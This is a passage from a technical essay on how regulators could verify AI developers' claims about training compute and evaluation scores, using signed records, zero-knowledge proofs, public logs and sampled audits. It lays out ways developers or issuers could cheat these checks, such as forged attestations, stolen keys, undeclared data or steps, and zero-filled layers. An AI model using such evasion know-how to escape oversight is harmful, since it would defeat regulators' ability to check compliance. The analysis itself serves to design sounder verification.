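Ordinary certificates can also be unreliable, but people can read them and compare them. In 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies pass security audits, of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. They said that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denied fabricating reports. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* covers the denial and later accusations by an employee. True or not, the group could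 make its case only because it had the text of the reports. If clients had shown zero-knowledge proofs about the reports instead, nobody could have seen the resemblance, because the randomness that hides the contents also makes proofs about two identical records look unrelated.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a more extreme example. The TEE.fail team forged a report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its software measurements were nonsensical. A person reading the report would have seen at once that it described no real program, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide this unless the predicate checked the measurements against the expected values. Reading the report would catch only careless forgers, since a careful one would copy the correct values, but real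 investigations often begin with a careless mistake.

Zero knowledge also makes it harder to recover from a stolen key. Suppose a regulator has received 400 proofs based on records from ten approved operators, and one operator reports that its key was stolen. If each proof shows which operator's key was used, the regulator can pick out the 40 or so that relied on the stolen key, though it can't tell which of those came from forged records. If the developers hid the operator's identity, all 400 are in doubt. Rejecting records dated after the theft doesn't solve the problem, because the thief can backdate forged records.

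The regulator can ask every developer for a new proof based on a list of keys that leaves out the stolen one. Developers with records from the other nine operators can comply in seconds. The rest must return to the tenth operator, which checks their records against its books and signs the genuine ones again with a new key. This works well if the books are intact, but DigiNotar's were not. It also reveals who used the tenth operator, so those developers lose some of the privacy that hiding the operator was meant to give them.

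Even a routine key change needs planning. The Ethereum Foundation notes that software must accept an issuer's new key without invalidating proofs made under the old one.

### Public logs

The DigiNotar breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Several organisations run the logs, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two of them. An intruder can still make a rogue certificate, but has to publish it before most people's browsers will accept it. The website's owner can then see the certificate and report it.

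The IETF's logs of signed statements could do the same for AI records if the developer had to prove, inside the same zero-knowledge proof, that its record's salted hash is under the log's latest Merkle root. Someone who stole the signing key would then have to add any forged record to the log, where the operator could notice an entry it hadn't made. The log also gives each record a date that the key holder can't change, so the regulator could still accept all records logged before the theft.

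The log is useful only if somebody watches it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare internet address that handles lookups for millions of devices. This seems to have been an honest mistake. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

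All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for a year and a half, although it runs logs and sells a service that warns customers about rogue certificates. Its alerts didn't cover IP addresses, it had no good way to filter the alerts it received, and it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Its staff then misfiled two private warnings. They reacted only when Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, posted the certificates to a public mailing list while three were still valid.

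Fewer people would monitor logs of AI records than monitor logs of website certificates. A false certificate harms the website's owner, who therefore has a strong reason to look for it, whereas a false compute record benefits the developer it describes. Other people see only a salted hash and can't tell whether the contents are wrong, so only the operator is both able and willing to spot a forgery. If the operator itself is lying, it will log the false record like any other. The log still fixes the time of the entry, which prevents the operator from inventing a suitable record after an investigation has begun.

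### Keys that expire

An operator can also limit the damage by using a new key each month and destroying the old one. Somebody who breaks in during October then can't sign records with the March key. If the operator lost one of the year's twelve keys, only about a twelfth of that year's records would be in doubt.

Verifiers must enforce the expiry dates on signing keys. Microsoft planned to retire its 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed the change, and the key still worked two years later. Schneier (2023), in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, says two things went badly wrong, in that the key left its secure hardware and was accepted after it had expired. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open the accounts of government departments. A regulator's circuit would have to check both the expiry dates and the kind of statement each key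 may sign.

Login tokens expire within hours or days, but a developer may want to use a record from March in November. The regulator then has to accept a signature from an expired key. It can't tell from the signature alone whether the operator made it in March or a thief made it in October, using a copy of the key that someone had forgotten to destroy. A log entry from March shows that the signature already existed then, so monthly keys work best with a log.

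The monthly keys also have to be independent of one another. AMD's attestation keys change with each firmware version to keep a leaked old key from endangering newer ones, but the chip derives them all from one root secret. With that secret, Shen and Qin could forge reports for any version.

### Requiring more than one issuer

So far, one compromised key has been enough. Suppose three issuers can each vouch for the same fact, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by theft, bribery or error. If the regulator accepts a record from any of them, a false claim can pass when at least one is compromised:

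1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If the regulator requires records from two of the three, a false claim can pass only when at least two are compromised:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Adding issuers therefore makes the system weaker under the first rule and much stronger under the second. Requiring all three to sign would reduce the risk to about 0.01%, but then any one of them could block an honest developer by going bankrupt or refusing to sign. If each issuer is unavailable 5% of the time, the developer would fail to get all three signatures 14.3% of the time. Requiring only two of the three would reduce that to 0.7%.

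The developer proves that it knows two records about the same subject and period, signed by two different approved issuers, and that both records meet the condition. The figures don't have to match. An operator's meter might show 25.92 million chip-hours and an auditor's count 25.80 million, both below the limit of 28.09 million. The list of approved issuers has to record who owns each one, because two keys belonging to subsidiaries of one company should count as a single issuer.

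The 0.7% depends on the compromises being independent, which they rarely are. Suppose each issuer still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but part of that comes from one shared event that affects all three:

| Chance of the shared event | Any one accepted | Two required | All three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
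| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A shared event with a 1% probability doubles the risk under the two-issuer rule and sets a minimum risk that extra signatures cannot reduce.

A single failure can undermine several safeguards at once, as some of the cases above show. TEE.fail affected both Intel's and AMD's processors because they encrypt memory in a similar way, so attestations from the two manufacturers aren't independent evidence against an attacker with physical access. DigiNotar's eight servers were in one network. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an allegation that Delve sent customers to outside audit firms that simply approved its reports. If that is true, the auditors' signatures added nothing to Delve's own work.

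Issuers can also depend on one another without any misconduct. If the auditor takes its chip-hour figures from the operator's meter, a faulty meter makes both records wrong. Before treating two signatures as independent evidence, a regulator should ask what each issuer measured, whose software it used and who paid it, since the developer pays every issuer in most of the arrangements discussed so far.

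Sakurai's system combines two issuers with different weaknesses. The manufacturer's attestation shows that a chip is genuine, and the organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for that chip's unique identifier. A key extracted from a second-hand server is useless here, because the organisation never certified that server. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. After attacks published in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Checking the extra certificate takes about 5 milliseconds.

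The design excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. But a developer that owns the data centre is itself the organisation, so it would be certifying its own chips. Physical security also doesn't stop a software attack like Shen and Qin's. Some attestations have only one possible issuer. For example, only Amazon can sign for the kind of TEE used in Attestable Audits, and according to the engineer at Ritual, that TEE gives no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

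Adding issuers also means more people know the developer's secrets. The same engineer points out that adding independent operators improves integrity, because one honest operator can expose a discrepancy, but weakens confidentiality, because every operator that holds the secret can leak it. If each of the three issuers has a 5% chance of leaking the record, the chance that at least one does is again 14.3%.

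### Hiding which issuer signed

If a developer proves only that some operator on the approved list signed its record, the regulator has to assume it was the least reliable one. A cheating developer will look for the operator with the worst security or the most bribable manager, and the regulator can't tell the resulting proof from one based on the best operator's record.

If the list has ten operators, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 40%. With fifty operators, it is 92%. Requiring two hidden signatures from a list of ten lowers the risk to 8.6%, which is still higher than the 5% for a single operator that the regulator can name.

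Browsers face the same problem, since most accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trust. Cloudflare concludes that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk. But browsers show which authority signed, and an expert who finds a Croatian test certificate on an American company's address will question it. A regulator who knows that the developer trains in Texas can insist on a record from the operator of the Texan site. If the proof hides the operator, the predicate has to include that check.

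Honest developers lose out as well. A company that pays for the most careful operator gets no credit for it, because its proof is only as convincing as the least trustworthy key on the list. The regulator can reduce the problem by keeping the list short or by dividing it into grades, so that the developer reveals only that its operator is in the top grade. A grade with only one or two operators would reveal or nearly reveal which one the developer used.

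### Opening records in a dispute

The regulator can't read the record when it receives the proof, so it needs a way to read it later. The developer can publish a commitment to the record and signature with each proof, and the circuit can check that the committed record and signature are the ones used in the rest of the proof. If a dispute arises, the developer opens the commitment for an investigator and can't substitute a more favorable record.

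A developer can say that it has lost the record. The regulator could treat a lost record as a false one, or it could require a sealed copy from the start. To make the sealed copy, the developer encrypts the record with an investigator's public key and proves that the encrypted file contains the same record the original proof relied on. The investigator's private key would then open every developer's records, which would make it a very attractive target for theft. Splitting the key among five custodians, so that any three of them together can open a file but fewer cannot, reduces that risk.

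A record forged with a stolen key is easy to detect once opened, because the operator can look up its serial number and find that it never issued the record. If the operator itself lied, the record will match its books, so the investigator has to compare the record with physical evidence, such as the number of chips in the building or the electricity company's meter readings.

Someone also has to start a dispute, and a proof gives the regulator almost no reason for suspicion, so the regulator should open some records at random. If it opens 10% of them, a developer that files four false proofs a year has a 34% chance of having at least one opened in the first year and a 72% chance within three years. Each opening takes away the secrecy an honest developer was promised, so the inspectors should have a duty of confidentiality and report only whether the record was genuine.

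Whether this deters anyone depends on the fine. If the regulator opens 10% of records and the investigation recognises half of the false ones it opens, a false record has a 5% chance of being caught, so the fine has to be twenty times what the developer gains from a false proof. If a false proof drew the maximum penalty described earlier for the EU's AI Act, a small company would face €15 million, enough to deter it from cheating for gains of up to €750,000. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover would face up to €300 million, enough to deter it for gains of up to €15 million. A large developer could have more than that at stake in a single model, since the training run in our example would cost €26 million even at one euro per chip-hour.

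Issuers should be liable too, but for now they usually try to avoid it. AMD's notice about TEE.fail ends with a standard disclaimer of any liability for the operation or use of its hardware. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face the legal exposure themselves. An issuer may also be unable to pay, as DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows. A regulator could require issuers on the approved list to carry insurance or post a deposit, but it would need to know which issuer signed the false record before it could claim the money.

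## Proving the computation itself instead of a signature

An issuer can lie, make a mistake or lose its key. A developer can avoid depending on one by proving the computation itself. It publishes a commitment c to the model's weights W and then proves a claim of this form:

I know weights W such that c is a commitment to W, and a model with weights W turns the input x into the output y.

For an evaluation, x is the whole test and y is the score. A proof of training makes the same kind of claim about the training program, which takes the dataset and starting weights as inputs and outputs the finished weights. Nobody signs a record, so there is no signing key to steal. But the developer has to prove that billions or trillions of multiplications were done correctly, whereas a proof about a signed record has to cover only a signature check and a comparison.

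### How a prover checks a neural network

A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Most provers for large language models check these sums with a method from the early 1990s called sumcheck.

Suppose the developer claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It arranges them in a table with T(0,0) = 3, T(0,1) = 5, T(1,0) = 2 and T(1,1) = 7, and commits to the table. The formula T(X,Y) = 3 − X + 2Y + 3XY gives the right number in all four places and extends the table to every other value of X and Y. The check then takes three steps:

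1. The developer adds up each row and sends the result as a formula, 8 + X. The regulator checks that the rows X = 0 and X = 1 give 8 + 9 = 17. It then picks a random row, say X = 4, which should add up to 12.
2. The developer sends the formula for that row, −1 + 14Y. The regulator checks that Y = 0 and Y = 1 give −1 + 13 = 12, and picks a random Y, say 2, which gives 27.
3. The developer opens its commitment at that one point and shows that T(4,2) is indeed 27.

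A developer who claimed 18 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random choice almost certainly leaves the developer with another false claim, and checking it against the commitment at the end exposes it. Each round halves the table, so a sum with a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In the zero-knowledge version, random masks hide the formulas.

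Networks also use functions such as exponentials, which aren't sums or products. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Checking the proof takes the regulator little work, but to produce it the developer has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving that step allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time. AI chips are also built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with 256-bit ones.

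### From small networks to 31 billion parameters

Three systems from 2024 illustrate the range of this work. Kaizen proves complete training steps, including the backward pass that works out how to change each weight. Proving one step takes 882 seconds for VGG-11, an image model with about 10 million parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). zkLLM handles models a thousand times larger but proves only that a model ran, not how it was trained. Proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes 803 seconds. The third system, by Tobin South and colleagues, turns such proofs into evaluation certificates, which show that a model with secret weights reaches a stated accuracy on public test data. Its largest model had about 250,000 parameters, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

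Progress since then has been fast but uneven. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek adapted for proofs, whose size stays constant and which need no trusted setup. In February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. Six months later an Israeli start-up named Attestable announced that it had solved the problem. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and it has raised $20 million, according to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. (It has no connection with the Attestable Audits protocol.)

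noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* sets out the figures in the company's technical post. On one H100, the prover handles 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, a text of 16,000 tokens takes about five minutes. A proof is 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 0.16 to 0.65 seconds. zkLLM's rate comes to about 2.6 tokens per second on an older chip, for a model less than half the size.

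Attestable's prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of what Gemma 4 can take, and it converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The company calls the results alpha and expects to make the prover faster. For a regulator, the more serious problem is that the post doesn't name the proof system. The post claims 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need about 2^100 operations, but outsiders can't check that claim without knowing the design. As of 12 August, noze had also found no public software for repeating the tests. A regulator should insist on a published prover, though a developer could use a secret one for its own quality control.

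### Testing a model without seeing it

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, is the closest of these systems to the test in the running example. The auditor first chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score. This order stops the developer from training on the questions or swapping in a tamer model once it has seen them.

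Liang and colleagues report that for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. For the smaller models, the commitment takes longer than the proof, at 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer makes it only once per model.

Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing each type of operation on synthetic data of the right dimensions and adding up the results, weighted by how often each model uses that operation. For the comparison across model sizes, they also estimated some of the times from fitted curves. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. The proof covers a copy of the model whose weights have been converted to integers, so the developer would still have to show that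 this copy behaves like the model it sells.

The system proves an evaluation result without relying on an evaluator to report the score honestly. It doesn't prove any training, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". A developer who had downloaded the weights, or trained them on a bank's stolen records, could produce the same proof.

Proving a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to a hundred multiple-choice questions would take about 3.6 hours, at 131 seconds per question, if each fitted into 512 tokens. That is practical for a test that a developer runs once per release. But the developer sees the questions, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them for the next model, whereas a TEE in the design by Schnabl and colleagues keeps them hidden. The evaluator also has to request another proof for each new prompt it wants to try, and the result has the same limits as any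 fixed test.

### Measured costs

Xia and colleagues ran six provers on A100 GPUs or ordinary processors in 2026. The table shows some of their results, with the slowdown compared with running the same computation without a proof:

| Prover | What it proved | Proving time | Slowdown | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | 48 s | 249× | 29 GB (GPU) |
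| DeepProve | A whole 270-million-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | Not measured | 260 GB (host computer) |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100× | 40 GB (GPU) |
| VeriLoRA | The same for 13 billion parameters | 327 s | Not measured | 56 GB (GPU) |
| VeriDP | One privacy-protecting training step of a very small network | 11 s | Not measured | 0.4 GB (host computer) |
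| Expander | One block of a language model | 9 to 14 s | Not measured | 6 GB (host computer) |
| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | 400 s | Not measured | 48 GB (host computer) |

The 7-billion-parameter model in the first row has 32 layers, so a proof of the whole model would take about 25 minutes. zkLLM's own developers reported about half that time for a model nearly twice as large, on somewhat different hardware and software. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

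Most of the proving time goes into commitments, table lookups or recalculating the model in the proof system's own arithmetic, depending on the prover and the length of the text. Provers ran out of memory, which stops a proof altogether, before moving data took up a large share of the time. Xia and colleagues also made four engineering changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and together they reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

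The result of their software check is more worrying for a regulator than the timings. In the reworked public version of zkLLM that they used, the proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it still passes if the prover changes them. This gap is similar to the missing limit in the toy signature circuit. The published protocol may be sound, but running that code can't verify which model a company used.

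A correct proof can still mislead a verifier about a model's size. In most language models, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer that produces only zeros passes the input on unchanged. A provider could advertise a model with 100 layers and fill 90 of them with zeros. The model would have the declared architecture and number of parameters, but the provider would need to compute only 10 layers to serve a user. Xia and colleagues cite a published attack of this general kind, in which the provider picks weights that reduce the model to a much smaller one. To rule this out, the verifier needs to know that the committed weights are the ones somebody tested.

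### A design for frontier training runs

None of these systems comes close to the scale of a frontier training run, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. An earlier analysis by Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated that proving such a run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving Meta's 78-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 100,000 years on the same cluster.

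Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to its intermediate results throughout the run and prove only those parts that an auditor picks at random afterwards. Their design has six steps:

1. The developer writes a specification of one training step, including every operation, the number format, the order of additions and the random seed that decides which data goes into which batch. It publishes a hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, but keeps the specification itself secret.
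2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" shows that the specification describes something the developer's machines can actually run.
3. During training, the developer computes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. It publishes them in a hash chain, where each entry depends on the one before, so it can't change an old entry without changing all the later ones.
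4. Taps or network cards record what the servers send one another.
5. When a stretch of training is over, the auditor signs the latest entry in the chain. Only then does it reveal a random number that determines which steps and values it will check. The auditor committed to this number before training, so neither side can steer the selection.
6. The developer reruns the selected computations and proves that the results match both the published roots and the recorded traffic.

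Suppose the auditor picks the entry in row 7 and column 12 of one layer's output. The developer uses row 7 of the layer's input, column 12 of its weights and the result to make a proof that hides all of these numbers from the auditor. The proof shows that all three belong to the committed data, and that multiplying the row by the column and adding the products in the declared order gives exactly that result.

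The order of the additions matters because GPUs round after each one. With numbers rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is still 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Shortcuts such as sumcheck rely on the order making no difference, so most provers first convert the model to integers, which means they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check the GPU's actual arithmetic, including the rounding, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

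It also requires every rerun to give the same result to the last bit. GPUs don't normally do this because they add numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive. In a test on eight H100s with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens.

The developer must also be able to recover the weights for any step the auditor picks. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so under this design the developer stores only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes. For older steps, the developer has to repeat the training from a saved checkpoint.

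### How much the samples catch

By default, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in each matrix it selects. If the developer falsified 1% of the entries, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

The same sample would miss a change to 0.1% of the entries about 1% of the time. A single false entry among the 33.6 million in a typical matrix would have a 0.014% chance of being sampled. Checks on the layer's output or on the network traffic might still expose it, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they have not formally proved how small a falsification could be and still benefit the developer.

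Sampling also makes the cost manageable. They estimate that a proof of one full step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would therefore cost $1.4 billion and take 80 years on those GPUs. They suggest ten full-step proofs per run, a few hundred medium-sized ones and 10,000 much smaller ones, for a total of $326,000.

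Even $14,000 is probably too low for a real step. The estimate assumes 2,048 tokens, whereas Llama's batches held about 16 million for most of its training. Each weight's update is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving one update in full would mean adding up nearly 8,000 times as many terms. The auditor could instead check random pieces of a batch, but the estimate doesn't include the work of proving that the developer combined the pieces correctly.

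### A running count of operations

For compute thresholds, the developer commits before training to a maximum, such as 10^26 FLOP. Each step proof then includes a running total F:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ 10^26

With batches the size of Llama's, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof after about 2.6 million steps. The count adds almost no computation to a proof.

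The counter reads the number of operations from the developer's specification and doesn't measure what the chips do. A developer who wants to stay below the limit will therefore try to declare a smaller run than the real one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do this:

| What the developer hides | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The committed weight matrices have the wrong shape |
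| Extra layers | The declared layers don't produce the committed results |
| Extra data | Some steps use examples that aren't in the committed dataset |
| Extra steps | The network record shows more exchanges than the developer declared |

Undeclared data is easy to find if there is a lot of it. If the developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps use undeclared examples, so seven random checks have only a 1 in 128 chance of missing them all. If it trains on 10% more data than declared, the auditor needs 49 checks to be 99% sure of finding an undeclared example. An audit of compute alone would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 proofs of full steps.

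A specification can match a regulator's definition of an operation more closely than a counter on the chip can, for example by excluding recalculated intermediate results. But the resulting count covers only the run the developer committed to, so it misses compute used to generate synthetic data and any second run elsewhere.

### Estimates and open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, which would be around the middle of 2029. Nobody has built the whole system, and only some of its components have been measured, such as the slowdown from doing additions in a fixed order.

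The contrast with the earlier figure of 5 × 10^5 is also smaller than it looks, because that figure is for proving an entire run. The new design proves only a tiny part of the run and relies on the threat of a random check to deter the developer from cheating on the rest. This is a sensible tradeoff, but it gives a statistical guarantee, whereas a complete proof would cover every operation.

The proposal lists 13 open problems. Three are on the critical path:

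- Engineers need a fast way to run the attention step, in which a model relates each token to the others, with a fixed order of additions. Existing methods slow the backward part of this step by 23% to 82%.
- The auditor must be able to match the bytes on a cable to particular numbers in the model. The software that sends them has no stable public format.
- Nobody has yet proved a complete backward pass for a language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The first target is a model with only a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this as the greatest risk, since a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

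Faulty hardware could also complicate enforcement. Chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing, and a training run the size of Llama's might contain hundreds of such errors. A failed check would then be ambiguous, because either a hardware error or a false claim could have caused it. Cankaya worries about this ambiguity in verification between hostile states.

The base design covers only dense pre-training in a single data centre. Many leading models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model, and developers spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Both are among the design's open problems. The proposal's original title contained the claim that zero-knowledge verification for frontier training "is possible", but Xia and colleagues cite it under a later, more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges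 for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

### Who the regulator still has to trust

The main attraction of proving the computation was that it needed no issuer, but the frontier design brings several back.

The first is whoever observes the network, since the developer produces all the other commitments. With taps, the regulator has to trust the people who installed and guarded them. With network cards, it has to trust a signing key in the developer's own building, as it does with processor attestations.

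The auditor's signature on the hash chain is itself a signed third-party statement that the chain had reached a certain entry before the auditor revealed which parts it would check. Someone who stole the auditor's key could sign a chain that the developer had written after learning the selection, with correct values in exactly the parts to be checked. An employee who leaked the secret random number in advance would make the same cheating possible without the key.

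The regulator must also trust the source of the data, because a proof of training is just as valid when the records are stolen or invented. For evaluations, the regulator must trust whoever wrote the questions and the answer key, because a developer can prove a perfect score on a test it wrote itself.

Finally, somebody has to check the software for mistakes. RISC Zero, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their reference system for generating proofs, is one of the systems in which researchers found a missing constraint. A proof of training needs far more code than a signature check, so there are more places where such mistakes can occur.

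### Choosing between the two methods

The methods suit different claims:

| Claim | Proof about a signed statement | Proof of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| This answer came from the committed model | A TEE has to sign each answer | Possible for models of up to 31 billion parameters |
| The model scored below 20 on this test | The evaluator has to report the score honestly | Possible for short texts and mid-sized models; the developer sees the questions |
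| The model learned from this hospital's data | An auditor has to watch the training | Practical only for small models so far |
| This run used less than 10^26 FLOP | The operator signs the chip-hours and somebody signs the speed | A design for dense pre-training, ready in 2029 at the earliest |
| No other run contributed to the model | The operators sign totals for all their sites | Not possible |
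| The developer had permission to use the data | The owner signs a licence | Not possible |

Proving facts about a signed document is much faster and cheaper than proving the computation itself. A system like Vega takes about a tenth of a second, whether the document describes a training run of a day or a year. A computation proof for one pass through a mid-sized model takes minutes, and the frontier design would add millions of dollars to a single run. Issuing the document can also cost money, since an auditor who watches a training run has to be paid, but most of the records considered here are already produced by billing or testing.

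Where they apply, computation proofs need less trust than signed statements, because they remove the chance that an evaluator misreports a score or an auditor overlooks a mistake in the training code. They can't establish anything about the world outside the computation, such as who owned the data or what happened in another data centre. Hardware attestation falls between the two in both overhead and the trust it needs. Chantasantitam and colleagues prefer it because they think the zero-knowledge alternatives don't meet all the requirements for efficiency, scale and versatility. That judgement dates from January 2026, before Attestable's launch, but it still holds for the largest models and for training.

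To enforce current compute laws, a regulator has little choice but to rely on signatures. It could start using computation proofs for evaluations of smaller models when an evaluator's honesty is in doubt or a developer refuses to hand over its weights.

### Using both

The two kinds of proof can also cover each other's gaps. In the biological weapons test, the evaluator could sign a hash of its questions and answer key together with the developer's commitment c. The developer would then prove that:

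1. The evaluator's signature on the hash and on c is valid.
2. The questions and answer key match the hash.
3. The model committed to in c scores below 20 on those questions.

The evaluator signs the test, and the computation proof shows that the score was computed correctly. The evaluator never handles the weights and cannot report a false result, but it still has to choose questions that measure the right thing.

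An operator's record can help rule out training compute that the running counter misses because it was used outside the committed run. Suppose a developer proves that its committed run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator signs a statement that the developer rented no chips beyond those assigned to that run. A large second run would then have to use another operator's chips or fit into gaps between the recorded exchanges. The regulator could also save money by accepting signed records in most cases and asking for computation proofs only at random or when a dispute arises. This would work only if the developer had made the necessary commitments during training, since it can't make them afterwards.

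Both proofs have to identify the model in the same way. An ordinary model digest is a SHA-256 hash, but zkLLMPoT uses a different kind of commitment suited to its proof system. Proving that the two match the same weights would require computing the SHA-256 hash inside the proof. For a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights, this means hashing about 400 million 64-byte blocks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 7,500 equations per block and one million equations per second on one GPU, so the proof would take about 35 days. An evaluator who has the weights can avoid this by computing the hash and the commitment directly and signing both in the same record.

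## What the proof adds to a certificate or a confidential audit

The operator in the running example could answer the regulator's first question by signing one sentence: "Between 1 March and 29 May 2026, account 4471 used fewer than 28,086,731 H100-hours at all our sites." An H100 running at its 16-bit peak speed would need that many hours to perform 10^26 operations. The evaluator could sign another sentence saying that the model with this digest scored below 20. The developer would hand over both statements, and the regulator would check two ordinary signatures. The regulator would learn as much as it would from a zero-knowledge proof, without learning the size of the cluster or the exact score.

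The regulator relies on the operator's word whether it receives a zero-knowledge proof or a signed conclusion, so the proof is no better as evidence that the figure is true. The proof also needs a circuit and proving software, in which researchers keep finding bugs. It is worth using only if it does something that a signed conclusion can't.

### Where a signed conclusion falls short

A proof can answer a question that came up after the operator signed. Suppose the operator signed the total chip-hours for each of the 90 days in 2026, and a law passed in 2028 covers any developer that used more than 2.1 million chip-hours in seven consecutive days. The 12,000 chips could provide at most 2,016,000 in a week, so the law doesn't apply, but the operator didn't certify that in 2026. A circuit can add up the daily totals for each of the 84 seven-day periods and compare each sum with the limit. However,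 the developer could also ask the operator for a new certificate, since the operator probably still has the totals in its billing system.

The older record has one advantage over a new certificate. In 2028 the operator would know which answer its customer wanted, but in 2026 it didn't know that the busiest week would matter, so it had no reason to adjust the figures for it.

Combining records from several issuers is harder with certificates than with a proof. In the earlier example with three operators, the signed ceilings were 1.92, 1.60 and 1.89 × 10^25 FLOP. If each operator certified only that its own share was below 10^26, the total could be almost 3 × 10^26. Each could instead certify a share below 3.3 × 10^25, a third of the limit, which would be true for all three. This works less well if one operator's share is 7 × 10^25 and the other two have 1 × 10^25 each. The first operator needs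 a much higher ceiling than the others, and anyone who sees the certificates learns where the main cluster is. A proof about the sum hides how the compute was divided. The developer could also pay an accountant to read all three records and sign the total, but then one more party knows the figures and could make a mistake.

A developer may also not want the operator to know who is asking. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out AI chips and build their own models, so the operator may be a competitor. If the developer suddenly requests a certificate about its busiest week, the operator may guess that an investigator or a potential buyer is interested. The developer can make a proof without telling the operator. For questions it can predict, it could instead collect certificates in advance.

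If the operator has gone bankrupt, nobody can issue a new certificate, but the developer can still make proofs from the old records. It could also show those records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Either way, the regulator should make sure somebody has kept the operator's books. Without them, an investigator would have nothing to compare the records with.

Finally, the developer may want to hide which operator it uses, perhaps to avoid telling saboteurs where its models are. An ordinary certificate can't hide the operator, since the regulator needs the operator's public key to check it. A trade association or other intermediary could read the certificate and sign its own statement that an approved operator had issued it, but a proof removes the need for an intermediary. A regulator should be more reluctant to accept this reason for using a proof than any other, because it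 would have to assume that the record came from the least reliable operator on its list.

### When salted hashes are enough

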